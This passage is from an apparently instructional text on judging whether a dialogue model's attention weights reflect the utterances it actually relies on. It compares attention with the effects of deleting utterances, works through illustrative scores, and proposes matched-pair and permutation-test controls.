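Attention matches the labels perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but deletion effects have an AUC of only 0.33, which is worse than chance. Spearman's rho between attention and deletion effects is 0.20, lower than the 0.30 for a recency baseline. Researchers who reported only the attention AUC would conclude that the model had found the right evidence, although its reply hardly depends on the description of the fault.

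Comparing utterances at similar distances from the response strengthens this conclusion. Deleting utterance 3, which is marked relevant, has an effect of 0.4. Its two neighbours, both marked irrelevant, have an average deletion effect of 0.3 and are on average equally far from the response. Deleting the relevant utterance therefore matters little more than deleting an irrelevant one in about the same place. The large effect of deleting utterance 5 may arise partly because the agent then speaks twice in a row, which is unnatural.

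Utterances 1 and 3 both describe the fault, so deleting either one might also have little effect while the other remains. To check, researchers would delete both together. If the combined effect were 0.7, close to the sum of the separate effects (0.6), duplication would not explain the low scores. If it were 4, the model would depend on the description of the fault, and deleting the utterances separately would not have shown this.

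When attention weights disagree with the human relevance labels, the effects of deleting utterances help to explain why. If deleting the highly weighted utterances has the larger effect, the model probably relies on the wrong utterances. If deleting the utterances labeled relevant has the larger effect, the model probably uses the right ones, but its attention weights don't reflect this.

In a real study, researchers would pair each relevant utterance with an irrelevant one that has the same speaker, a similar length and the same distance from the response, using another conversation if necessary. The average difference in deletion effect between the paired utterances then measures how much more the model relies on the utterances people consider relevant. A permutation test can show whether chance could explain that difference.
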